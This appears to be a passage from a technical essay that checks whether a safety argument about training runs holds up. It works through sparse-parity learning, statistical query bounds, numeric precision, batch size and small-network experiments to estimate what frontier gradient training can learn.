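Both derivations use the same inequality, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. It does confirm that the batch size cancels and that parameters and examples enter as a product. The result of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doesn't prove that SGD fails on parities. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs.

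### The largest k within the budget

Since binom(n,k) is the product of the first k factors in the sequence n/1, (n−1)/2, (n−2)/3 and so on, the largest k within the budget is the number of factors that can be multiplied before the product exceeds it. For n = 1,000, the first ten factors give 2.6 × 10^23. The eleventh, 990/11 = 90, raises the product to 2.4 × 10^25, above the budget of 1.7 × 10^25, so the largest k is 10.

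| n | Largest k | binom(n,k) | binom(n,k+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.9 × 10^25 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.6 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 4.2 × 10^22 | 8.3 × 10^27 |

The values of k in the first two rows are close to the cutoff, and the factor of one half in Szörényi's form would change them to 30 and 11. In the other two rows, the next value of k would need a budget at least a hundred times larger.

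At n = 100, the number of candidate sets peaks at about 10^29 for k = 50 and then falls. Finding 71 hidden positions is the same problem as finding the other 29, so k = 71 is also within the budget, and the bound excludes only values of k from 30 to 70. When n is 87 or less, the budget exceeds binom(n,k) for every k, so the bound excludes none of them.

For fixed k, the largest n the budget covers is about 6 × 10^12 when k = 2, 460 million when k = 3, 290,000 when k = 5, 1,500 when k = 10 and 160 when k = 20.

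Other runs give similar values. MAI-Thinking-1, the Microsoft model, had a query budget of about 10^24 in the main phase of pre-training. The largest k within this budget is 26 for n = 100, 10 for n = 1,000, 6 for n = 10,000 and 4 for n = 1,000,000. For Nesov's estimate of the largest run of 2026, with a budget of about 2 × 10^26, the values are 32, 11, 7 and 4. The second budget is about 200 times the first, but it raises k by at most one at the three larger values of n.

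The bound also translates into a number of tokens for a model with a given number of parameters. The next table does this for n = 100 and a model with 10^12 active parameters, assuming each token is one example.

| k | binom(100,k) | Minimum tokens | Minimum FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 × 10^13 | 17 | 1.0 × 10^14 |
| 20 | 5.4 × 10^20 | 5.4 × 10^8 | 3.2 × 10^21 |
| 29 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^13 | 7.4 × 10^25 |
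| 30 | 2.9 × 10^25 | 2.9 × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| 50 | 1.0 × 10^29 | 1.0 × 10^17 | 6.1 × 10^29 |

The first row is practically useless as a lower bound. Any learner needs about 44 examples to single out a 10-sparse parity on 100 bits, so a minimum of 17 adds nothing. One of Microsoft's chips, at its actual training speed, performs the minimum of 10^14 FLOP in a fifth of a second. The invented example in the safety argument, with ten features out of a hundred, has the same n and k. Premise 3 is false for that example because the training run is about 10^12 times larger than the bound.

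### Comparing with tokens alone

Gradient training computes N numbers from each token, one per parameter, so binom(n,k) should be compared with N times the number of training tokens. Comparing it with the number of tokens alone would be correct for a learner that makes a single query per token, but for gradient training it makes parities look much harder than the bound implies.

| Quantity compared with binom(n,k) | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
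|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 10^13 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| D = 10^14 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| nD, with D = 10^13 | 11 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| ND = 1.7 × 10^25 | 29 | 10 | 7 | 4 |

The entries are again the largest feasible values of k. Someone who used D = 10^13 would conclude that a 10-sparse parity on 100 bits was just out of reach.

The third row corresponds to the bound as theorists often state it, in examples rather than queries. A small network whose number of neurons doesn't depend on n makes about n queries per example, so n^k queries become n^(k−1) examples. This conversion doesn't hold for a large language model, which has far more than n parameters.

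This matters in a recent application of the bound to language models. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) built a task in which the model reads 16 random bits and writes 16 pairs of bits. The first bit of each pair is free, and the second must be the parity of that free bit, the matching input bit and the second bit of the previous pair. They fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on 1,024 worked examples and then applied reinforcement learning, but the model learned only the format of the answers. Part of their explanation is that weakly learning a k-sparse parity on n bits takes Ω(n^(k−1)) examples in the statistical query model.

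With the unknown constant set to 1, n = 16 and k = 3, that bound is 256 examples, fewer than the 1,024 the model had. If n instead counts all 47 bits that precede the last answer bit, the bound is 2,209 examples, more than the model had. Counted in queries, the training run far exceeds the bound, since a billion parameters times 1,024 examples is about 10^12, while there are only 16,215 ways to choose three bits out of 47. The bound therefore doesn't explain the failure on its own, and Amani and colleagues say that their argument is simplified and that the true difficulty depends on the model. In the same experiment, the model learned the task when they revealed most of each solution at first and then gradually less.

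### Long examples and rare data

So far the calculation has treated every token as one example of the parity problem, which is very generous to the training run. In text, an example with n bits would normally occupy many tokens and provide one label. If each example fills a sequence of L tokens, a run contains D/L examples, and the query budget falls to ND/L. Writing one bit per token makes L equal to n. If an example fills one of Microsoft's pre-training sequences, L is 16,384. (A million bits would not fit into such a sequence at one bit per token, so for n = 1,000,000 the bits would have to be features of the text, with many features for each token.)

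Most training data is also irrelevant to any given behaviour. If only one token in a million is relevant, the number of useful examples falls by a factor of a million, and the budget drops to 1.7 × 10^19.

| Assumption | Budget | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token is an example | 1.7 × 10^25 | 29 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| One bit per token, L = n | 1.7 × 10^25 / n | 24 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
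| L = 16,384 | 1.0 × 10^21 | 20 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| One token in a million is relevant | 1.7 × 10^19 | 17 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| L = 16,384, and one sequence in a million is relevant | 1.0 × 10^15 | 11 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| One token in a million is relevant, and the rest add noise | 1.7 × 10^13 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The last row divides the budget by a million, which assumes that the irrelevant tokens don't disturb the gradient components that carry the signal. This would be true of parameters that affect the output only on relevant text. Almost every token contributes zero to the gradient for such a parameter, and an average of mostly zeros is unusually precise. Feldman and colleagues define an oracle to capture this effect. When a property holds with small probability p, an estimate of p from t examples has an error of about √(p/t), well below the usual 1/√t.

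Suppose instead that every token affects every parameter about equally. The signal in the average gradient is then a million times weaker, because only one token in a million contributes to it, while the noise stays the same. The square of the signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of 10^12, and so does the effective budget. Real networks presumably lie between the two cases. Long sequences raise the same problem, since a language model in pre-training learns to predict every token and not just the label. Sequence length therefore reduces the budget by a factor between L and L².

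These corrections considerably reduce the largest k that fits within the budget, especially for small n. The parity of ten features out of a hundred still fits in every row except the last, where the budget is about 4% too small. The conversion is too rough for that shortfall to be meaningful.

The same arithmetic applies to behaviour that a model could learn only from the scores in reinforcement learning. Each score multiplies the gradient for one episode, so an episode provides N queries and counts as one example. With 34.7 billion active parameters and 10^7 to 10^8 episodes, a run like Microsoft's has a budget between 3.5 × 10^17 and 3.5 × 10^18. The largest k within this budget is 15 or 16 for n = 100, 7 for n = 1,000, 4 or 5 for n = 10,000 and 3 for n = 1,000,000. If the bits describe the task rather than the model's attempt at it, the budget could be up to 128 times smaller, because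 the model attempts each task 128 times.

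## Whether the bound binds a real training run

The test ND ≥ binom(n,k) assumes that SGD learns about the data only through approximate averages. This assumption is premise 2 of the safety argument, and whether it holds depends on the network, the batch size, the number format and the order of the data. A run that extracts more than approximate averages from its examples could learn parities far beyond its query budget.

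### Errors that carry information

An oracle's errors can hide the answer, but the error in a real gradient comes from the particular examples in the batch, so it contains information about them. If the batch is a single example and the first layer of the network multiplies the input by a weight matrix, the gradient for the weights into one neuron is the input times some number. Each update then adds a multiple of one input to those weights.

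Gaussian elimination shows how much individual examples are worth. Let s₁ to s₅ equal 1 for hidden positions and 0 for the others. The three examples from the five-bit table give three equations modulo 2:

s₁ + s₃ + s₄ = 1

s₁ + s₂ = 1

s₁ + s₂ + s₄ = 0

Adding the last two equations gives s₄ = 1, so position 4 is in the hidden set. By the second equation, exactly one of positions 1 and 2 is also in the set. Since k = 2, positions 3 and 5 are not. The first equation then gives s₁ = 0, so the hidden pair is {2,4}. A learner who did not know k would need two more independent equations.

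A learner needs fewer than n + 2 random examples on average to get n independent equations, and solving them takes about n³ operations regardless of k. For n = 1,000 and k = 500, there are about 10^299 candidate sets, but about a thousand examples and a billion operations are enough.

Wrong labels quickly ruin this method, because solving for one unknown usually requires adding about half of the equations. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a sum of 50 equations is wrong 32% of the time, and a sum of 500 is wrong almost half the time. Even with noise, though, some learners can do better than statistical query learners. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a method for noisy parities that runs in time 2^O(n/log n), as *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) notes, while a statistical query learner needs 2^Ω(n) queries.

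SGD can carry out elimination on a network designed for it. In Abbe and Sandon's network, some weights serve as memory, and the rest of the network uses the memory and the current example to compute what the memory should hold next. It then controls the derivatives so that the SGD update changes exactly the right weights. The starting weights encode the algorithm but not the hidden set. For parities on n bits, the network has size about n² and on the order of log n layers, so 1,000 bits would take perhaps a million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The network tolerates a small error in every weight at every step, up to 1/(n²t) for an algorithm that uses t examples. With n = 100 and t = 200, this is 5 × 10^−7, about eight times the largest rounding error of FP32 for a number near 1, but far less than that of BF16.

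Nobody trains a language model from such starting weights. But the construction means that any proof that SGD cannot learn parities must restrict the network, the batch size or the precision.

The network processes one example per update. In an average over a large batch, the details of single examples mostly cancel, and for such averages Abbe and Sandon prove a limit that holds for every network. If the run adds random noise of standard deviation σ to each gradient component, the probability of a wrong prediction is at least

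1/2 − (J/σ) · (1/b + 1/binom(n,k))^(1/4).

J is the sum, over all updates, of the typical length of a gradient when the labels are random. If the reference run makes 100,000 updates with batches of 10^8, the term in brackets is at least 10^−8 and its fourth root is at least 0.01. Even if every gradient had length 1, so that J = 100,000, the formula would give a positive number only for a noise level σ above 2,000. Real training adds no noise of that size, so the theorem rules out nothing for this run, even though it applies to every network.

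### Batch size and precision

A run that adds no noise still rounds its gradients. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out how much rounding it takes to reduce SGD to statistical queries. In their model, a run computes the gradient for each example, cuts off every component at −1 and 1, averages over b fresh examples, and rounds the average to a multiple of ρ with an error of up to ¾ρ. They prove two results:

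- If b is below 1/(8ρ), SGD on a suitable network can match any method that learns from examples.
- If bρ² exceeds C·log(TN/δ), SGD on any network can do no more than a statistical query learner with TN queries of tolerance ρ/8. T is the number of updates, δ is a small allowance for extra error, and C is a constant with no stated value.

When T and N are polynomial in n, the second condition amounts to b being well above log(n)/ρ².

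The first result relies on counting. If a gradient component averages a quantity that is 0 or 1 for each of the b examples in a batch, the true average is a multiple of 1/b, so a learner who knows it to within less than 1/(2b) can recover the exact count. The learner can use these counts to read a whole example. It fixes a few opening bits, say 0110, and counts the examples in the batch that begin with them. If there is exactly one, other components of the same gradient show each of its remaining bits. If there are several, the learner adds a bit to the opening and tries again on the next batch.

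Each added bit halves the number of matches, so with random inputs and b = 10^8, extracting one example takes about 30 batches. Elimination needs about 110 examples at n = 100, which would take about 3,300 updates. MAI-Thinking-1 received 224,000 updates, so a frontier run has more than enough of them, and the obstacle is precision.

Yang's theorem does not settle whether the bound applies to a real training run, because each query in the theorem draws its own examples. A learner restricted to single-bit queries of this kind is strictly weaker than one that sees the examples, even without rounding. Abbe and colleagues show that this weakness disappears when many queries share a batch, as the components of a gradient do.

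The second result holds because coarse rounding can hide sampling error. When the batch average is much closer than ρ to the average over all possible data, the rounded gradient could equally have come from that full average. The run then gets only information that a statistical query would also have given it.

The thresholds depend heavily on the number format:

| Format | ρ | SGD can match any method for b below | SGD cannot go beyond statistical queries for b well above |
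|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 (E4M3) | 2^−4 | 2 | 256 × log n |
| BF16 | 2^−8 | 32 | 65,536 × log n |
| FP32 | 2^−24 | 2.1 million | 2.8 × 10^14 × log n |

With BF16, a frontier batch of 10^8 tokens is above both thresholds, which would make the run a statistical query learner. With FP32, the same batch falls between the two thresholds, where nobody knows how powerful SGD is.

The BF16 result is uncertain because it depends on the constant C and on how examples are counted. With the reference run's 100,000 updates and 1.7 × 10^12 parameters, and δ = 0.01, the logarithm in the theorem is about 44, which puts the upper threshold at 2.9 million times C. The standard inequality for averages of bounded quantities gives C ≈ 128. The threshold is then nearly 4 × 10^8, about four times a batch of 10^8. A sharper proof might close this gap, but the batch size is also uncertain. If each parity example fills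 a whole sequence, Microsoft's batches contain only about 8,200 examples. That is far below the upper threshold for BF16. It is also below the lower threshold for FP32, under which a suitable network could learn any parity by elimination.

Floating-point rounding also differs from rounding on the theorem's fixed grid. On the grid, the rounding error is the same for a gradient of 0.0001 as for a gradient of 1, while in floating point it is proportional to the number. A gradient component for a hard parity is almost entirely sampling noise, about 10^−4 for a batch of 10^8, and BF16 rounds a number of that size by at most 4 × 10^−7. This error is about 250 times smaller than the noise, too small to hide it, so the argument for the second result fails. The counting method fails too, because the error is still 40 times larger than the contribution of a single example, 1/b = 10^−8. FP32 would be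 precise enough for counting, since it would round the same number by about 6 × 10^−12. Real runs mix the formats, and neither result describes the mixture.

Where the second result applies, it gives a limit close to that of the query-budget test. For BF16 the tolerance ρ/8 is about 0.0005, so the reference run's 1.7 × 10^17 queries can cover at most about 7 × 10^23 candidate sets, compared with 1.7 × 10^25 under the query-budget test. At n = 100, the smaller limit lowers the largest k from 29 to about 26.

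The second result holds for every network, while the first only asserts that some network exists. Abbe and colleagues emphasise that their construction needs an extremely particular initialisation and "doesn't look anything like deep learning in current practice". The statistical query bound therefore does not apply to a run below the lower threshold, but nothing suggests that an ordinary network would benefit.

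### A lower bound for unmodified SGD

Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, study plain SGD without the oracle or added noise, for targets that depend on only a few directions in the input space. Most of their results concern Gaussian inputs, for which Hermite polynomials are used as parities are for bits. Hermite polynomials of different degrees are uncorrelated, and sums of them can represent any target with finite variance.

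The information exponent k* of a target is the lowest degree, starting from 1, at which the target correlates with a Hermite polynomial. It is 1 for x, 2 for x² and 3 for x³ − 3x. A product of k smoothed sign functions, each of a different coordinate, has k* = k and is the closest counterpart of a k-sparse parity. Barzilai and Shamir prove that when k* is at least 2, SGD needs on the order of n^(k*−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors.

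The proof treats the weights as a random walk. Each update adds a multiple of a random input, so while the updates are mostly noise, the weights point in a random direction. A random direction in n dimensions has an overlap of about 1/√n with the direction the network needs to find. The useful part of the gradient scales as the overlap to the power k* − 1. For n = 1,000 and k* = 5, the overlap is about 0.03 and the useful part is about 10^−6. After T updates, the useful parts add up to about 10^−6 T and the noise to about √T. The useful part matches the noise when T reaches about 10^12, which is n^(k*−1).

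The theorem makes several assumptions that a frontier run does not satisfy:

- Every update uses a single fresh example. Barzilai and Shamir expect larger batches to reduce the number of updates but not the number of examples.
- The loss is the correlation loss, which depends only on the product of output and label, and the learning rate is at most of order 1/√n.
- The gradients have no rare, very large values. The measure of this is the gradient condition number, which compares the largest possible squared gradient with the smallest typical one in any direction. It must not grow with n. Barzilai and Shamir prove this for two-layer networks but assume it for deeper ones. In Abbe and Sandon's network it becomes infinite.
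- For deep networks, n must be much larger than the square of the first layer's width. With a width of 10,000, this means more than 10^8 inputs, even before the unknown constants.

The theorem also doesn't cover AdamW or Muon. The sign-based SGD in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* is closer to the optimizers used in practice, because it behaves much like Adam when the steps are small. It needs about n^(k−1) examples for parities on actual bits, so that is a reasonable guess for how many standard training needs, though not a proven minimum.

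The next table gives the largest k that fits if parities follow this rule. Under the query budget, the largest k was 29, 10, 7 and 4 at the same values of n.

| Examples needed | Examples available | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n^(k−1) | 10^14 (every token) | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| n^(k−1) | 10^13 (every token) | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| n^(k−1) | 6 × 10^9 (10^14 tokens, one example per 16,384) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
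| n^(k−1) | 10^8 (one in a million of 10^14) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| (n/k)^(k−1) | 10^14 (every token) | 22 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

The last row uses the more exact form of Barzilai and Shamir's bound, which divides n by a factor of order k* before raising it to the power k*−1. At n = 100 this division raises the largest k from 8 to 22, so the simpler formula, n^(k*−1), is safe only when k is very small compared with n.

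The number of parameters does not appear in the table, although it made up half of the query budget. For two-layer networks with random Gaussian weights, Barzilai and Shamir show that width affects the bound only through logarithms. Every neuron starts with about the same small overlap, so adding neurons hardly helps. Other starting weights give a different result. In *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) consider two-layer networks that receive gradients with a bounded error. They find that the number of examples times the effective width, which is the number of independent functions needed to approximate everything the neurons compute, must reach about n^(k−1). Their construction connects each neuron to a small pool of inputs, and a neuron whose pool contains all but one of the hidden positions gives a strong signal about the missing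 one.

For the parity of ten features out of a hundred, n^(k−1) is 10^18, which is ten thousand times 10^14 tokens. Under Singh and colleagues' rule, an effective width of 10,000 would make up the difference. A language model might resemble their network more than a Gaussian one, because attention lets it concentrate on a few positions, but no one has proved whether it does. So whether a run of 10^14 tokens could learn the safety argument's invented example depends on which of two plausible rules applies.

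### Where the statistical query model overstates the difficulty

Barzilai and Shamir also list problems that SGD solves with far fewer examples than the statistical query model predicts. These cases matter for safety arguments because someone relying on the model would wrongly conclude that a run could not learn something.

Their own example is a parity with k = 1, where the label equals one of the n input bits. The oracle answers each query with a whole vector, as a gradient step does, and only the total length of its error is limited. With tolerance τ, learning takes at least τ²n/2 queries. For a million bits and τ = 0.1, this is 5,000 queries, each equivalent to about 100 examples. In practice, SGD on a simple two-layer network finds the bit after a number of updates of order log n, and the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. The signal in the relevant component has size 1/√n, or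 0.001, so an oracle that puts its whole error there can easily erase it. Sampling noise, by contrast, is spread over all million components and leaves the signal visible.

In another case, estimating the average of random n-by-n matrices, the model predicts that the number of examples grows as a power of n, but SGD needs only about log n. In a third, finding a hidden direction in noisy matrices, the model predicts about n² examples, but gradient methods need about n. These cases show that a statistical query bound cannot be applied to SGD without a separate argument for the specific problem. They do not show that the bound for parities with larger k is too high, and experiments have generally found such parities hard for ordinary networks.

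Barzilai and Shamir give that argument for one function related to parity, the sine of a weighted sum of n Gaussian inputs, where the weight vector has length √n. They prove that SGD on two-layer networks of polynomial width makes practically no progress on this function in exp(n^(1/3)) updates. The bound is superpolynomial and does not rely on an oracle, but it grows slowly at first. It is about 100 updates at n = 100, 22,000 at n = 1,000 and 2 × 10^9 at n = 10,000, and it exceeds 10^14 only when n is above about 33,000. The theorem also holds only when n is above some threshold, which it does not specify.

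### Repeated passes and ordered data

All of these lower bounds assume that every update uses fresh, independent examples, whereas frontier runs repeat some of their data. Repetition does not reduce the sampling error, but it can make new information available.

When a single neuron is trained on an example, the first update changes its weights by an amount proportional to the label y. When the same example returns, the neuron's input has shifted by a multiple of y, so the second gradient contains terms in y² as well as y. These terms can reveal structure that correlations with y alone do not. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) finds that they improve on one-pass SGD only if the learning rate is large enough.

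*Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the gain for targets that depend on a single direction. The relevant number is then the generative exponent, the lowest degree at which some function of the label correlates with a Hermite polynomial. For polynomial targets it is at most 2, however large the information exponent. The polynomial x³ − 3x has information exponent 3 and generative exponent 1. With 10,000-dimensional inputs, one-pass SGD needs about 10^8 examples to learn it. According to *Repetita Iuvant* (2024), SGD that reuses its data needs about 10^4. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) proves that two steps on the same batch are enough for a large class of targets.

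This mechanism does not help with parities. Their label y is always +1 or −1, so y² is always 1 and every function of y is a constant plus a multiple of y. This makes the two exponents equal. For the same reason, general statistical queries are no stronger than correlational ones.

However, a network can also memorise repeated examples, after which its gradients depend on peculiarities of the sample. Abbe and colleagues analyse the extreme case, in which every update uses the same m examples. SGD on a suitable network can again match any method if ρ is below 1/(8m). To prove that it can do no more than statistical queries, they now need m to exceed C·TN·log(1/ρ)/ρ², because the run's queries can depend on the data. For the reference run in BF16, this is 6 × 10^22 times C. Even with C = 1, that is several hundred million times more examples than 10^14 tokens could supply. Real runs fall between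 this case and training on fresh data. Abbe and colleagues expect similar theorems for random batches from a fixed training set but do not work them out. Small networks can learn sparse parities from repeated passes over a fixed sample, often long after they have memorised it. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) proposes a way to shorten this delay.

The order of the data can matter even more than repetition. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) considers inputs that follow a random walk, so successive examples are similar. If two successive inputs differ in a single bit, the label changes exactly when that bit is one of the k bits in the parity. With a loss that compares successive examples, a two-layer network with about n neurons learns any k-sparse parity in a number of updates proportional to n, using batches of about n examples. For fixed k, this takes about n² examples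 instead of n^(k−1). Language models do not normally train with such a loss, but their training text contains many near-duplicates and small variations, and the lower bounds assume that there are none.

### What is proved, and for which networks

The results that hold for every network assume added noise or coarse rounding, together with large batches of fresh examples. No documented frontier run clearly meets these conditions. If one did, the hidden set would not have to be random. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* points out that independent random starting weights make all input positions equivalent, so a network that fails on a typical set of k positions fails on any particular set of that size. This is useful for safety arguments, which concern a specific behaviour rather than a random one. But the symmetry lasts only until training begins. A model already trained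 on a trillion tokens no longer treats all features alike, and it may have learned to combine exactly the ones that matter.

The proven results for standard networks are narrower. Barzilai and Shamir's bound is unconditional for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs, the correlation loss and one pass over the data. For deep networks, it depends on an assumption about the gradients that nobody has verified at scale. In their longer paper, Abbe and Sandon conjecture more generally that a function is hard for SGD when it has almost no correlation with the output of a randomly initialised network.

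No theorem proves either lower bound, n^(k−1) examples or ND ≥ binom(n,k), for a transformer trained with AdamW or Muon on partly repeated text. Both are conjectures about such a run, so premise 2 of the safety argument currently needs experimental support.

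## What training experiments on small parities measure

Experiments on small problems can test the conjectures about n^(k−1) examples and about the query budget, and can supply some of the constants that the theorems leave out.

In 2022, Barak and colleagues trained about 10^8 networks, most of them tiny, on sparse parities. They used n of 10, 20 or 30, k of 2, 3 or 4, and batches of 1 to 1,024 fresh examples. Their fifteen types of network included two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons, single neurons with wave-shaped activation functions, and the PolyNet, which multiplies k weighted sums of the input bits. A type passed a problem if, at the best of four learning rates, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test examples. Every type passed every problem at every batch size within 10^5 steps. A small transformer also passed, but only with the Adam optimizer and batches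 of at least 16.

Successful runs finished within 10^5 steps, so with a batch size of one they used at most 10^5 examples. That is about four times n^(k−1), which is 27,000 for n = 30 and k = 4. A single neuron has about 30 weights, so its query budget was at most 3 × 10^6, or about 110 times the 27,405 candidate sets. Both conjectures are therefore roughly accurate for small networks on problems of this size.

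### How the networks find the hidden bits

Barak and colleagues show that the gradient differs slightly between hidden bits and the rest, which gives training a way to find the hidden set even though a partly correct guess at it does no better than chance. Their argument can be illustrated with a single ReLU neuron, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise, with all its weights set to 1. If bits and labels are written as +1 and −1, training pushes the weight on bit i by the average of y·xᵢ, counted as 0 wherever the sum is negative. If bit i is hidden, xᵢ cancels its copy in y, so y·xᵢ is a parity of k−1 bits. Otherwise, y·xᵢ is a parity of k+1 bits. The sign of the sum is a majority vote of the input bits, which correlates more strongly with small parities than with larger ones.

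In the five-bit example with hidden pair {2,4}, the push is 3/16 for bits 2 and 4, and −1/16 for bits 1, 3 and 5. With enough training examples, this difference reveals the pair.

The expected gradient on the hidden bits' weights shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. For odd n and even k, an exact formula for majority votes also gives the constants. With n = 31 and k = 4, the expected gradient is 0.0025 for hidden bits and about a ninth of that for the others. The sampling noise falls to 0.0025 after about 80,000 examples, which fits the experiments' limit of 10^5 steps.

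With n = 101 and k = 10, the push is 5 × 10^−8, and it equals the noise after about 2 × 10^14 examples. Identifying all ten bits reliably would take several times more examples. The formula n^(k−1) gives 10^18, which is about 5,000 times too high. By this calculation, a run of 10^14 tokens would fall only slightly short of learning the invented example in the safety argument, provided every token counts as an example.

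Barak and colleagues also compared this mechanism with random search, in which SGD would move at random until it hit the right set of bits. A random search is more likely to first succeed on its first try than on any later one, so some runs would finish almost at once, but none of a million runs did. Runs that shared starting weights but saw different data took similar times, which also suggests steady progress rather than luck. The weights on the hidden bits grew long before accuracy rose above 50%, so a flat accuracy curve is poor evidence that a model is not learning a parity.

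The experiments also support premise 2 of the safety argument, that SGD learns only through approximate averages. A network of 100 neurons learned parities with n = 50 and k = 3 even when Barak and colleagues flipped 49% of the labels at random. Gaussian elimination would fail at that noise level, so the network was presumably not implementing it.

### Proved guarantees and observed times

Barak and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of steps SGD needs to train a simplified PolyNet. They divide the n bits into k equal blocks and assume that each block contains one hidden bit. The bound is (3n/k − 2)^(2k−1) steps, multiplied by explicit logarithmic factors. For n = 30 and k = 3, the first term is 28^5, or 1.7 × 10^7. The logarithmic factors raise the bound to about 2 × 10^10 steps for a 1% error rate and a 1% chance of failure from unlucky data. The ordinary PolyNet learned parities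 of this size in under 10^5 steps, about 200,000 times fewer. The two networks differ, but a gap this large shows that a proven upper bound can be useless for predicting how many steps training will take.

Sign-based SGD still has the best theoretical result for a standard kind of gradient training. It needs about n^(k−1) examples and a number of neurons that depends only on k. The full conditions in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* include large factors that this estimate of the examples omits. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, with the unspecified constant set to 1 and a 1% chance of failure, the network needs about 45 million neurons. The main term in the batch size is n^(k−1), or 10^27. A factor of 2^k/((k−1)!)² reduces it to 8 × 10^18, and powers of logarithms then raise it to about 10^41. The paper's tests go no further than n = 20 and k = 4, where a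 network of 128 neurons reached 97% accuracy with batches of 2,048.

A deeper network needed far fewer than n^(k−1) examples. Barak and colleagues trained four-layer networks that square their intermediate values, which suits parities because a parity is a product of bits. One with only 432 parameters learned a parity with n = 30 and k = 7 within 500,000 steps of 32 examples. That is at most 1.6 × 10^7 examples, whereas n^(k−1) is 7.3 × 10^8, so n^(k−1) with a constant of 1 can't be used as a minimum for k = 7. The run is still consistent with the bound ND ≥ binom(n,k), because its query budget was up to 3,400 times the number of candidate sets.

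### Width

Barak and colleagues found that widening a network did not proportionally reduce the number of steps it needed to find the hidden set. They tested k = 3 and n of 30, 40 and 50, with widths from one neuron to 3 million and a thousand runs at each setting. Beyond a moderate width, the number of steps levelled off, and extra neurons mainly made very slow runs rarer. If the network had searched in parallel, with each neuron testing different candidates, a network a thousand times wider would have finished about a thousand times sooner.

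At n = 50, the widest network has about 1.5 × 10^8 weights in its first layer. A single batch of 128 examples gives it 1.9 × 10^10 queries, about a million times the 19,600 candidate sets. One batch could have been enough by the test ND ≥ binom(n,k), yet the network took about as many steps as much narrower ones. Nearly all its queries were redundant, because the neurons started out alike and received similar gradients. Most of a frontier model's queries could be redundant in the same way.

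Extra width can help with other starting weights. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) initially connect each neuron to only s randomly chosen inputs. The learning problem is much smaller for a neuron whose inputs include all the hidden bits, and a wider network is more likely to contain such a neuron. For s larger than k, they prove that n²(s/k)^(k−1) examples are enough, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

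For n = 100, k = 10 and s = 20, the prediction is about 5 million examples. Only one neuron in 94 million includes all ten hidden bits, so the network needs roughly that many neurons and about 10^10 weights, fewer than MAI-Thinking-1 uses for each token. The single neuron with all weights equal to 1 needed 2 × 10^14 examples for nearly the same problem. Nobody has tested the prediction at this size. On small problems, Edelman and colleagues ran 50 trials for each combination of width and dataset size, and wider networks succeeded with smaller datasets. Sparse starting weights also helped on 16 classification tasks with real tabular data.

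These results don't contradict the earlier width experiment, which used standard starting weights and unlimited fresh data, and measured steps rather than examples. But they make it risky to assume that a large model gets no benefit from its width. A model whose neurons or attention heads already respond to different small groups of features is more like the sparse network.

Edelman and colleagues also extend the statistical query bound to account for success by chance. With a tolerance of 1/√b, their version implies that for some hidden set, the probability that training gains any information about it is at most 2ND/binom(n,k). For n = 10,000 and k = 8, there are 2.5 × 10^27 candidate sets. The reference run's ND of 1.7 × 10^25 is smaller by a factor of about 150, which limits its probability to at most 1.4%. The bound therefore does not rule out success for a run that falls slightly short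 of it, and a developer who trains many models has many chances to succeed.

Singh and colleagues tested their rule, under which more examples can make up for less effective width, on parities with k = 3 and n from 5 to 11. The total effective width needed to learn the parity, summed over all training steps, grew roughly as n², as the rule predicts. At n = 10, more width kept speeding up the fit to the training examples, but beyond a certain point it no longer helped with new ones. The researchers suspect that the output layer then fits the sample so quickly that little error remains to train the first layer. They also suggest that SGD with a constant learning rate uses weak signals less efficiently than explicit averaging would.

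### Optimizers and the sizes reached

The optimizer also changes the measured times. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* rescales each layer's gradient matrix so that training advances at the same speed along all the matrix's main directions, which is close to what Muon does. On parities with (n,k) of (400,2), (100,3) and (50,4), ordinary SGD went through a long plateau before it generalised, while the modified method needed only a few passes over the data.

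*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports experiments in which a network learns many sparse parities at once, and the loss falls as a power of the network's size. The exponent was consistently lower when Adam averaged the squared gradient over far fewer steps than usual. The measured exponent therefore depends on the optimizer's settings as well as on the parity problem.

Recent studies have not moved to much larger problems. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) still uses n = 40 and k = 3, with a two-layer network of 1,000 neurons and the transformer design from 2022.

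| Source | Problem with the most candidate sets | Number of sets |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | n = 11, k = 3 | 165 |
| *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* | n = 20, k = 4 | 4,845 |
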